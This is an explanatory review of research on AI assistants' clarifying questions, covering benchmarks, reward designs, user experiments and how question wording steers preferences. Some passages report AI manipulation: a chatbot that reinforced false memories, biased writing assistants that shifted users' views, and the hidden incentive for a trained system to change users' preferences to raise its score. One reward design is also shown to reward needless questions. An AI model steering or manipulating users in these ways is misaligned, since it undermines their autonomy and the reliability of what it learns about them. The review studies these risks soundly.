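*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks. Annotators put three to five gaps in each task by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding contradictions. For example, one database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Most gaps become visible only after the agent starts working. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the request.

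The instructions tell agents to ask a simulated colleague about anything they can't work out. The colleague answers only if a question targets one of the gaps, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". The score, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of questions that target a gap) with recall (the share of gaps the agent asks about):

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. In the table below, a task counts as solved if at least one of the agent's three attempts succeeded.

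| Model | Tasks | Questions per task | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 1.7 | 54% | 23% | 32.1% | 86% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 6.6 | 36% | 59% | 44.5% | 89% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 4.5 | 54% | 61% | 57.5% | 91% | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 | Programming | 1.8 | 52% | 27% | 35.6% | 67% | 1% |
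| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 2.7 | 48% | 36% | 41.1% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 4.7 | 26% | 35% | 29.9% | 69% | 9% |

On the programming tasks, Claude asked 4.7 questions per task, more than the roughly 3.6 gaps there were to ask about, but still missed nearly two-thirds of the gaps. GPT-5.4 asked fewer than two questions per task, and almost half of those were off target.

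A reasonable question lowers an agent's Ask-F1 precision if it is too broad or concerns something the annotators hadn't listed. But a repeated question counts as on target if it asks about information missing from the request. Every task is missing some information, so the benchmark can't measure how often an agent would interrupt someone whose request was complete.

Newer models solve many more of the tasks. In early December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page ranked Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 77%, while GPT-5.4 had 10%. These appear to be success rates. Since an agent can't pass a task without closing every gap, the best models must now be finding most of them. But needless questions don't lower a success rate, so these models may still ask many of them.

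### Which questions help software agents?

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied what is worth asking about when someone reports a software bug. They sorted the information in bug reports into six categories, such as error messages and software versions, and removed one to three categories from each report. Removing this information cut an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7% across 700 shortened reports.

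The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict success from the remaining categories, and used Shapley values to divide the credit among them. A Shapley value is the change in the prediction from adding one piece of information, averaged over every possible order of adding the pieces. Suppose the predicted success rate is 20% with no details, 40% with the error message, 20% with the software version and 50% with both. The error message adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is 25 points. The version adds 0 or 10, so its value is 5.

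Error information had the highest average value (0.18), followed by details of how to write the fix (0.10). A description of the correct behaviour averaged 0.06. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the order is tentative. The researchers also argue that the details people omit most often aren't the most useful ones, but this is uncertain because the paper's text and table list different categories as the one most often missing.

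Vijayvargiya and colleagues also checked whether users could answer the questions that GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano asked. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. "Share the stack trace" (the record of where a program crashed) is answerable, but "What is the middleware execution order?" usually isn't. As the number of questions rose, the share that users could answer fell and the success rate levelled off. They suggest that the irrelevant material from extra questions cancelled out any benefit. Their test is probably too strict, though, because a real user could look up a version number that she hadn't included in the report.

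Finally, they trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters, to ask questions before the agent starts work. It earned rewards for questions that users could answer and that targeted valuable information, and for avoiding redundant or generic ones. These are the results on 250 shortened reports:

| Who asked the questions | Problems solved | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
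| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| CLARITI without the value reward | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI recovered three-quarters of the lost performance and did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Of its questions, 26% were about error information, compared with 10% of GPT-5's. CLARITI asked no questions on one problem where GPT-5 asked only unanswerable ones.

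Both rewards seem to have helped, but asking fewer questions isn't enough. An earlier version of CLARITI, trained only to imitate examples, asked 1.5 questions per problem. Its questions were slightly more answerable than GPT-5's and about as relevant, yet the agent solved only 24.2% of the problems.

### How many mistakes is a question worth?

Any single score for accuracy and questions has to put a price on a question. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, tested a simulated household robot that helps the same people over several days and can ask what they need before it acts. They scored it with this formula:

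U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks a question every second step scores 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6. A robot that never asks and is right 70% of the time scores higher, at 0.7.

That penalty for asking seems too high. Each day in the experiment has 12 hourly steps, so the robot that asks would ask six questions and make about one mistake a day, while the silent robot would make three or four mistakes. Many people would answer six short questions to avoid two or three mistakes. Yet a robot that asked six questions a day would score only 0.67 even if it never made a mistake.

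The penalty for asking a question also changes for reasons unrelated to the user. An extra question raises the score U only if it adds more than U correct steps, so it must add more than three times as many for a robot scoring 0.7 as for one scoring 0.2. The length of a step matters too. If the researchers divided the day into 24 half-hour steps and accuracy stayed the same, six questions would be one every four steps. The robot that asks would then score 0.9 / 1.25 = 0.72 and win.

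The value-of-information rule instead compares the time a question takes the user with the time it is expected to save. In this example, each question prevents 0.4 mistakes on average. If the manager loses 30 minutes to a mistake, a question is worth asking if it takes her less than 12 minutes. If she loses 10 seconds because the robot brings the wrong mug, the limit is 4 seconds. He and colleagues acknowledge that their formula treats every question as equally burdensome.

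Setting a better penalty for asking would require data on how much questions annoy people and when they give up on an assistant. These experiments lack that data because they all used simulated users. Dutta and colleagues call their counts "dissatisfaction signals", but simulated users don't get annoyed or abandon a conversation. The closest evidence is still *Ask Less, Ask Better*, in which people rated tiring conversations that they had only read.

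### Why fixing one error can cause the other

Suppose 20 of 100 requests are unclear, and a model asks about 8 of those and 8 of the clear ones. Its developers then adjust it to ask more often, and it asks about 16 unclear requests and 32 clear ones. It now misses 4 unclear requests instead of 12, but it asks 24 more needless questions. To reduce both errors, the model has to get better at telling unclear requests from clear ones.

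Luo and colleagues saw this trade-off when they told Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step before choosing. It answered too early after 13% of unhelpful replies, down from 16%, but it asked again after 87% of precise replies, up from 52%. They got better results with ClarifyAgent, a system that tracks missing details and guesses what type of user it is talking to. With the same model, ClarifyAgent asked again after 18% of refusals, down from 56%, and also answered too early less often. But it sorted users into the same six types the researchers had used to write the replies, and real users may not fit them.

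Training rewards can also push a model to ask too much. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. A question therefore increases the reward on average if it has more than a 25% chance of targeting a gap. A bonus for the share of gaps found lowers that threshold to about 15%, so the model could gain reward by asking even if five out of six questions were useless.

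Precision and recall both improved on new tasks, and training on database tasks also helped with programming. But the model never trained on a complete request, so it could not learn when to ask nothing. The paired tasks from Liu and colleagues would test this better, because an agent that always asks scores zero on them.

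## Can questions change the preferences they are meant to find?

Most of the methods described so far assume that a question reveals what the user wants without changing it. But psychologists have found that the wording of a question can change what people report, and that people often form a preference when asked about it.

### Smashed cars and casino bets

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, changing the verb for each group of nine students. The average estimate was 40.8 mph for "smashed", 34.0 for "hit" and 31.8 for "contacted".

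The students may simply have been unsure of the speed and let the verb sway their estimates. To find out whether the verb could also change memories, Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment with 150 students and asked them a week later whether they had seen broken glass in the film, which showed none. Of the 50 who had heard "smashed", 16 said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 who had heard "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not been asked about speed.

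Researchers can check a memory against the film, but they have nothing similar for a preference. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, describes an experiment that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran in a Las Vegas casino, with pairs of bets like this one:

- **Safe bet:** an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
- **Long shot:** a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

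Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose each about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Even among people who had chosen the safe bet, 87% priced the long shot higher. Slovic explains that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough, while people choosing between bets focus more on the chance of winning.

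Economists tried hard to eliminate these reversals, for example by raising the stakes. They eventually succeeded in markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but few conversations with an assistant resemble such markets.

Slovic expects people to construct preferences mainly when a choice is important, complex or unfamiliar. The manager probably has a settled view on fiscal quarters, but she may not have decided whether the board's report should explain a bad quarter or just present it. The way the agent asks about that could affect what she decides.

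### How an assistant's question can steer

Loftus and Palmer define a leading question as one whose form or content suggests the desired answer or leads the person to it. An assistant could do this in at least six ways, probably without its developers intending any of them:

| Way of steering | Example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | "How should the report explain the bad quarter?" | Assumes that it should explain it |
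| Incomplete menu | "Would you like charts or tables?" | Leaves out plain text |
| Order | Asking about lost customers, then about the overall tone | Puts the losses in her mind first |
| Default | "I'll include staffing unless you object." | Makes one choice effortless |
| Attention to one attribute | "How polished should it look?" | Makes appearance seem important |
| Summary | "So you want a reassuring report?" | Invites her to accept the agent's interpretation |

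*Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) tested whether a question's presuppositions can change what people remember. Loftus showed students a film with no school bus in it, then asked some of them, "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?" A week later, 26% of them said they had seen a bus, compared with 12% of students who had initially been asked whether they saw a school bus and 6% of those who had been asked nothing about one. Question wording also affected what people reported about their own lives. Loftus asked 40 people about their headaches, and those asked whether they got them "frequently" reported an average of 2.2 a week, while those asked whether they got them "occasionally" reported 0.7.

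Offering a list of answers can have a large effect on how people respond to surveys. When Pew Research Center included the economy in a list of issues, 58% of people chose it, but only 35% named it when asked an open question. Only 8% of those who heard the list gave an answer that wasn't on it, compared with 43% of those asked the open question. An assistant that offers four options could therefore get few complaints even if it leaves out what many users want.

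The order of questions can affect people's answers. Lumen Learning's *Constructing Survey Questionnaires* gives the example that people who first report how often they go on dates are more likely to base their rating of life satisfaction on their dating. Drawing attention to a product feature can have a similar effect on purchases. In a controlled shopping experiment, a feature counted for more in people's choices if a recommendation program included it, and there was evidence that the effect lasted into later choices made without the program.

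A summary is useful because the user can correct it. *From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a system that watches someone choose between two options, writes down what it infers about their preferences, and asks them to affirm or edit each statement. Their edits and affirmations then guide what the system learns. If someone affirms a plausible but wrong statement, the error becomes part of the system's model of their preferences. This is a risk because people who have answered clarifying questions spend less time checking the response they get, as Zheng and colleagues found.

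Here are two versions of one question for the manager:

- **Leading:** "How should the report reassure the board about the bad quarter?"
- **Neutral:** "Should the report explain last quarter's results, just present them, or do something else?"

The leading version assumes that the board needs reassuring, and the word "bad" could influence her answer much as "smashed" did. The neutral version still has to list one option first, so an assistant that asks many people the same question should vary the order of the options.

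### GATE's test found no shift

Li and colleagues checked whether GATE's interviews had changed people's preferences. For each test case, such as whether an email address was valid, they compared the share of people who said yes after an interview with the share who said yes after writing a prompt. The two shares were generally close, and the researchers saw no sign of a shift.

This is mildly reassuring, but the test could have missed quite a lot because it compared groups instead of measuring the same people before and after the interview. If an interview pushed 15% of people towards yes and another 15% towards no, the group's overall answers would look unchanged.

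The groups were also small. If about 75 people had an interview, 25 wrote a prompt, and roughly half of each group said yes, a gap of 20 percentage points between the groups on one test case wouldn't be statistically significant. A shift in the same direction across many cases would be easier to detect.

Writing a prompt may change preferences too, because it makes people think about the subject. A group that neither wrote prompts nor answered questions would have been a better comparison. The interviews lasted only five minutes, and GPT-4 was told to ask informative questions, so the results don't rule out an effect from months of conversations or from questions designed to sell something.

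### Chatbots that did influence people

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery. Three of the four groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One misleading question was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", but the robbers had arrived on foot.

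One group filled in an online form, and another answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot. A third talked to a chatbot based on a language model, which was instructed to agree with and reinforce each answer. When someone confirmed that the camera was there, the chatbot praised their attention to detail and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people remembered.

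| Interview | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed and elaborated | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The scripted chatbot and the form didn't differ significantly, so there is little evidence that chatting itself misleads people more than filling in a form. The misleading questions had an effect in both formats, and the agreement and elaboration added to it. An assistant does something similar when it replies "Great choice!" to every answer and then explains why the choice was great. But Chan and colleagues built their chatbot to strengthen false memories, so these percentages are a poor guide to the effects of ordinary clarifying questions.

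Writing assistants can shift opinions as well as memories. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. The suggestions affected both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. The researchers compare the suggestions to a default, because they make some opinions easier to express than others.

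*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports similar results from two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most participants didn't notice the bias or its influence, and warning them beforehand or afterwards didn't reduce the effect. The suggestions also had more influence when they came from the assistant than when they were shown as fixed text, partly because people worked the biased views into their own writing.

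That last finding may apply to clarifying questions, since someone who answers a leading question also puts the suggested view into their own words. The rest applies less well because these assistants pushed one side of a public debate, whereas a clarifying question is usually about a private choice and doesn't argue for anything.

Recent experiments on asking people about their preferences have mostly not tested whether the questions steer those preferences. Saracay and colleagues, for example, ran a sweater study in which they counted any preference that people wrote down as a success, so they didn't test whether different examples would have led to a different preference. Their simulated shoppers can't reveal steering either, because each shopper has a target item from the start and an assistant can only help the shopper discover what they like about that item.

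Kim and colleagues found that people began to form preferences about how the system should ask questions. Their follow-up lasted three days and included only three people. Nobody seems to have run the most useful experiment, which would randomly vary the wording of an assistant's clarifying questions and then track people's choices for weeks.

### Why a system might gain from changing its users

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* tested for a shift partly because of an earlier concern about systems that predict behaviour. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) considers a recommendation system scored on how accurately it predicts what users will click. The system can improve its score by learning more about its users, or by changing them or which people use it so that clicks become easier to predict. The paper calls this kind of change, caused by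 the system's own behaviour, auto-induced distributional shift.

Suppose the manager is evenly torn between a report that explains the quarter and one that just presents it. After a neutral question, she is still equally likely to choose either, so the agent's guess is right 50% of the time. After a leading question, she chooses the explanation 90% of the time, and the agent is right whenever she does because it always guesses the explanation. The agent's uncertainty has fallen from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. A score based on that drop would be 0.53 bits, even though the question created the preference it was meant to find.

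If leading questions earn higher scores, training makes them more likely, even if the system has no intention to manipulate anyone. The paper calls an incentive hidden when a system behaves as if it weren't there, and warns that a change to the training method can cause the system to start acting on it. For example, a model rewarded over a whole conversation has more opportunity to gain from changing the user's preferences than one rewarded for a single prediction.

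GATE's interviewer followed a prompt and wasn't trained on its prediction score, so this incentive couldn't have shaped its questions. The training methods described earlier mostly use simulated users with a fixed hidden intent, which a model can't change to earn a higher reward. The problem is more serious if developers train assistants on real people's later choices. That would fix many faults of simulated users, but a model could then earn a higher reward by changing what people want.

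### Helping someone decide

An assistant can't uncover a preference that doesn't exist yet. Saracay and colleagues give the example of a new hiker who doesn't know that boots come in different widths, or that tread depth affects which ground is safe to walk on. An assistant that avoided these subjects for fear of influencing her could leave her with the wrong boots. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that developers should consider how AI systems help form preferences, as well as whether the systems match the preferences people already have.

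Slovic quotes a proposal that people who design environmental surveys should work as "architects" who help build a defensible statement of value, rather than as "archaeologists" who uncover one. He also discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that doctors can't just supply facts and step back if patients form their preferences while the doctor explains the options. MacLean thinks doctors should help patients construct a preference deliberately, without dominating them, though he gives no simple rules for this.

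This is a good argument for explaining trade-offs, but it doesn't justify pushing people towards one answer. Telling the hiker about boot widths gives her a reason she can check by trying on a pair. Asking "How much extra would you pay for proper support?" may raise the price she accepts without giving her any such reason. Explaining and pushing are harder to tell apart when an assistant has to choose which of 50 true facts to mention, especially if the shop pays for the assistant.

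### Tests that could separate help from steering

Researchers could look for steering in several ways, each of which has a weakness:

| Test | Evidence of steering | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly give people different neutral wordings | Their answers depend on the wording | All the wordings may share a bias |
| Ask again weeks later, without the assistant | People return to their earlier view | A planted preference may last |
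| Give groups assistants that lean in opposite directions | The groups' choices move apart | Real assistants may lean less strongly |
| Explain how the assistant chose its questions | People want to change their answers | People may not recognise the influence |

The first test is easy to run and estimates the minimum share of people whose answers depend on the wording. Apart from chance differences between the groups, if 60% of people choose an explanation under one wording and 40% under another, at least 20% would have answered differently if they had seen the other wording. The true share could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

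Whether a preference lasts is limited evidence of whether the questions created it. In the study by Chan and colleagues, the false memories from the most misleading chatbot were just as common a week later. People can also change their minds for good reasons, such as learning something new. A delayed test also needs a comparison group. False memories nearly doubled among people who had no interview, perhaps because the first memory test had mentioned the false details.

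Researchers might also compare what people say they want with what they later choose, but a mismatch wouldn't show that anyone had steered them. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of an AI response mattered to them and then rated responses from 21 models. Features the survey hadn't asked about, such as length and formatting, were at least as closely linked to the ratings as text-based measures of the seven qualities.

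## Do people get better results when the assistant asks?

Studies that test clarifying questions on real people measure at least five different things, and a gain in one often comes without a gain in another.

| What the study measures | Typical test | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the questions | People rate how relevant a question is | Whether the answer improves the result |
| Satisfaction | People rate the assistant afterwards | Faults they didn't notice |
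| Effort | Time taken, words typed, or a rating of mental demand | Whether the effort was worth it |
| Quality of the result | Researchers compare it with a known target | Whether the user would have chosen that target |
| Catching errors | Researchers plant a fault and count who accepts it | How often real responses contain faults |

Suppose an agent asks a manager two good questions before writing a quarterly report. She may like the questions, and the report may suit the board better. But if she then assumes the agent understood everything and only skims the report, she is more likely to miss a wrong revenue figure.

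Two experiments that didn't test clarifying questions show how far these measures can diverge. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, researchers gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them what might be wrong and whether to seek care. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026), the language models alone identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who had a coding agent finished a web-development task more accurately than people who wrote the code themselves with a chatbot's help, but then scored much lower on questions about their own code.

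### Closer matches with fewer answers

Pranav M R and colleagues trained an assistant to ask about missing details in requests for images, then tested it on people. The training worked like this:

1. A language model splits a very detailed description of a photograph into separate details, each with a yes-or-no check such as "Is the car red?"
2. The program hides between 1 and 15 of the details, and a model rewrites the rest as an ordinary request.
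3. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, asks one question for each hidden detail. A simulated user with the full description answers only what the assistant asks.
4. The assistant writes a final description. Its reward is the share of hidden details that a judge model finds there.
5. The program repeats this 32 times per request and makes the assistant's choices in the better-than-average conversations more likely.

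Comparing conversations about the same request matters because some details are easy to guess. If every conversation includes the same correct guess, the average score rises too, so no conversation gets extra credit for it.

Training raised recovery of the hidden details from 27.7% to 78.2% with simulated users who answered every question. When the assistants couldn't ask questions, the untrained one recovered 14.8% and the trained one 13.6%, so the gain came from better questions rather than better guessing. The researchers also trained a version on simulated users who might stop answering at any point. This version did slightly worse with such users than the first version did (65.9% against 69.1%).

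In the human experiment, 76 participants each completed six rounds, three with the trained assistant and three with the untrained one, for a total of 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to reproduce it, and answered as many of the assistant's questions as they liked, up to 15. The program then generated one image.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
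|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last row compares the final image with one generated from the participant's first prompt, on a scale where identical images score 1. The trained assistant's gain was nearly twice as large as the other assistant's, but both gains were small, and nobody asked participants whether they could see the difference. One of the four similarity measures compared the written description with the photograph. On that measure, the final description matched worse than the first prompt with both assistants, though the drop was smaller with the trained assistant.

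People spent less time on the task, but it is unclear whether they found it easier. They read and wrote more words, because the trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer and drew answers about 17 words longer. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stopped sooner because they felt they had already communicated enough. The long questions may also have tired them. Part of the 94 seconds saved was probably waiting time, since the trained assistant generated about half as much text per round, counting its hidden reasoning.

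The untrained assistant also asked a question at every turn, so the experiment is good evidence that better questions improve results, but weaker evidence that asking at all does. Participants decided when to stop the questions, so the experiment also doesn't test whether the assistant can tell when to stop. In simulations where the trained assistants made that decision, they stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less.

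Participants could also see the photograph throughout, so they could check it to answer almost any question, but the manager has no finished report to check when her agent asks what tone she wants.

### Satisfied users check less

Zheng and colleagues tested whether answering questions first affects what people do with an assistant's response. They gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a night in New York. Half got a response straight away, and the other half first answered two multiple-choice questions.

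Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. For the smart lock, one part required installation within a week but let people choose between fitting the lock themselves and paying someone. Each person saw three responses. One met all the requirements, and the other two each broke one. For example, a faulty response might match someone's preference for fitting the lock themselves but recommend a bracket that takes two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot the fault by comparing the response with the requirements, which stayed on the screen.

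| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| "The assistant understood" what mattered, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Time spent reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Participants found the questions useful, rating them 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10. But their ratings didn't differ significantly from the other group's on how useful the responses were, how demanding they were to evaluate, or how much participants trusted the assistant.

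The questions seem to have made people more likely to accept both correct and faulty responses, but no worse at telling them apart. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and faulty responses was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them. If one response in ten were faulty and the rates stayed the same, then out of every hundred responses, people who were asked questions would accept about 13 more correct ones and one more faulty one. That is worthwhile when people are choosing earbuds, but perhaps not when they are emailing the board, where a mistake could do more harm.

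People who had answered questions accepted more responses partly because the responses suited them better. They asked for changes to suit their preferences in 11% of cases, compared with 19% for people who were asked none. It is less clear whether they overlooked more faults or noticed them and accepted the responses anyway. They named the fault in 30% of faulty responses, compared with 38% in the other group, but that difference could be due to chance.

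The experiment may understate the problem for other kinds of error. In a pilot with 21 people, six identified a broken requirement and only one identified a factual error, so the researchers dropped factual errors from the main study. On the other hand, nobody had to use the lock they chose, and people might check more carefully if they had to.

### Was it the questions or the personalised answer?

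Most of the faults that people accepted concerned topics the questions had covered. Participants who answered questions left 60% of responses with such a fault unchanged, compared with 43% of responses with a fault elsewhere. The 43% is close to the 39% that participants who answered no questions left unchanged.

One explanation is that a question followed by an answer makes the matter feel settled, as in Clark and Brennan's account of grounding. But the user and the assistant can agree that the user wants to fit the lock themselves without knowing whether the bracket will arrive in time.

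The other explanation is that people were responding to the text. The paragraphs about those matters followed the participant's own choice, while the remaining paragraph followed a randomly picked option. People may look less closely at advice that fits them, however the assistant learned what they like. This is plausible because *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) links personalised AI to more superficial engagement in reading.

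Zheng and colleagues think both effects contributed, but their data can't separate them. People who had answered questions felt less need to double-check anything, even the part they hadn't discussed, which fits the first explanation slightly better. Familiarity could also explain some of the time saved, since these participants had already thought about two of the three topics.

A further experiment could separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of personalisation. One new group would get the same personalised responses, based on a form they had filled in earlier instead of questions. If they checked as little as people who had just answered questions, personalisation would be the likelier cause. A second group would answer questions and then get a response that ignored their answers, though this might make them suspicious of the response.

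The cause matters less to someone whose assistant both asks and personalises. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such an assistant should run extra checks on the parts of its response that use the person's answers, because people are least likely to check those parts themselves.

### Health: better ratings, no clear wish to return

In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed their own health questions with two chatbots, in random order and without knowing which was which. One was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version of it trained to ask for context. The trained version asked for context in its first reply 88% of the time, compared with 8% for the original.

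When participants compared the two assistants directly, they found the one that asked questions more helpful, better suited to their situation, and better at asking relevant questions and understanding their goal. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, help in achieving their goal, or which assistant they would choose next time. The assistant that asked questions also showed its answer in a separate column, so some of the preference may have been for the layout.

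The layout of the clarifying questions mattered. In an earlier round of interviews, they were mixed into long answers, and only one of ten people answered them directly. Some hadn't noticed them, and one took them for "rhetorical questions to consider".

These ratings don't show whether anyone ended up better informed about their health. *SymptomAI* (2026) describes a study better suited to testing that. Researchers randomly assigned 13,917 people to five versions of a symptom checker, some of which were instructed to ask follow-up questions, and clinicians assessed the suggested diagnoses.

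### Data work: faster on the harder tasks

Chen, Case and colleagues (2025) ran the cleanest test of adding questions, using *Dango*, a tool for cleaning up data tables. If a user tells Dango to delete rows with "an excessive amount of missing values", it can ask what percentage counts as excessive. Each of the 38 participants used three versions of the tool, two of which differed only in whether they asked clarifying questions.

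People took 3.5 minutes per task on average when the assistant asked questions, 32% less than when it didn't. They needed 1.43 attempts instead of 1.66. The time saved was statistically significant for three of the seven tasks, and those three all involved complex or conditional operations. People were slightly slower with questions on two of the other tasks, though each figure comes from only five or six people.

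Everyone finished their task correctly with either version, so the questions saved time but did not improve the final result. Confidence was also nearly the same, at 6.34 out of 7 with questions and 6.18 without. It was 5.31 with the simplest version, which summarised its work loosely instead of explaining each step, so most of the gain in confidence came from the explanations. Mental demand and effort did not differ significantly.

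### Writing: an advantage that editing may remove

In *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models* (Tix, 2024), 65 people requested any short document they liked, such as a letter to parents of a school robotics club. For each request, a model asked three questions and then wrote two versions, only one of which used the answers. People preferred the version that used the answers for 41 of the 71 documents and the other version for 25.

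Participants could then ask for changes to both versions, and they did so for 36 documents. After the changes, they preferred the version based on their answers in 18 cases and the other version in 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample is small, and participants chose whether to request changes, but the result is plausible because people who can correct a draft have less need to answer questions first. Still, 74% of participants agreed that the questions had made them think about their request in new ways.

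The comparison wasn't quite fair either. For the version that used the answers, the model was also told to produce a high-quality document with "creative original insights". For the other version, it had only the original request and a shorter general instruction. CollabLLM's writing trial also had good results, but its assistant had learned to do more than ask questions.

### Programming: questions that helped people understand

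Questions don't always make people less aware of what they are accepting. In *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026), 14 programmers added features to a website for managing academic conferences. Each did one task with Claude Code, which wrote a plan for them to approve, and one with Aporia, which asked yes-or-no design questions such as "Should reviewer identities be hidden from authors?" Both tools used the same model.

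Afterwards, the programmers described from memory what their code did. With Aporia, 4.7% of the rules they described conflicted with the code, compared with 12.1% with Claude Code. One person wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but anyone could open the papers as PDFs. The programmers also made about three times as many design decisions with Aporia, without reporting significantly more effort or mental demand. A few found some of Aporia's questions irrelevant, too detailed or too obvious.

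This looks like the opposite of the smart-lock result, but the tools differed in more than their questions. Aporia kept every answer in a visible list, which several people used to check their understanding of the design. It also turned each answer into automatic tests, which may have kept the code closer to what people had asked for. If so, their descriptions would match the code better even if they didn't understand it any better. The study had only 14 participants, too few to tell which feature made the difference. Still, a list of past answers is easy to add, and it could help the manager check her report.

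### Ratings of questions on their own

In some studies, people judge clarifying questions they never had to answer. *Curiosity by Design* describes a coding assistant that uses a classifier to decide when to ask. Student research assistants compared a trained model's questions with those the same model wrote before training. They preferred the trained model's questions for precision in 68% of 100 cases, but for fit with the programming task in only 45%, with many ties.

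In a second test, ten students read 50 pairs of finished chats. In one chat of each pair, the assistant asked a clarifying question and got a reply before answering. In the other, it answered directly. The students judged the answer after a question to be more correct in 66% of cases and never less correct. But a language model had written the replies to the questions, and nobody in the study needed a program written.

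This is weaker evidence than the other experiments provide. Someone who only reads a question can't tell whether the answer would improve the result, which is also a problem with the ratings used in training. Raters who read a finished chat also don't see the effort involved. The clarification model took 133 seconds on average to produce its questions, and the raters didn't have to wait for them.

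### The missing comparison

The next table shows what each experiment compared asking with, and who decided what the result should be.

| Study | People | Alternative to the questions | Whose goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pranav M R and colleagues | 76 | Questions from an untrained model | The researchers' |
| Zheng and colleagues | 180 | An immediate answer | The researchers', with some choices left open |
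| Chen and colleagues | 38 | A step-by-step explanation that people could edit | The researchers' |
| Kasibatla and colleagues | 14 | A plan to approve | The researchers', with the design left open |
| Sayres and colleagues | 130 | An ordinary chatbot | The participants' |
| Tix | 65 | An immediate draft | The participants' |

None of these studies compared asking a question with plainly stating an assumption while people worked on something they needed. The data-cleaning and programming studies come closest, because an editable explanation and a plan both show people what the system has assumed. Asking did better in both studies, but the researchers had set the tasks. *ARCS* (2026) let eight people ask a database some of their own questions, but it compared two ways of asking for clarification.

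The questions in these experiments may also be better than the ones people usually get. Zheng and colleagues, for example, chose their 18 from 54 candidates. In the laboratory studies of web search, poor questions did harm.

In a better experiment, people would bring their own tasks, and the same model would respond with a question, a stated assumption or a silent guess, chosen at random. Participants would then correct the result, if they wished, and researchers would record the total time, their satisfaction and whether they were still satisfied a week later. Testing whether participants catch errors would be harder, because planting an error in someone's real report is acceptable only if the researchers reveal it before anyone uses or shares the report.

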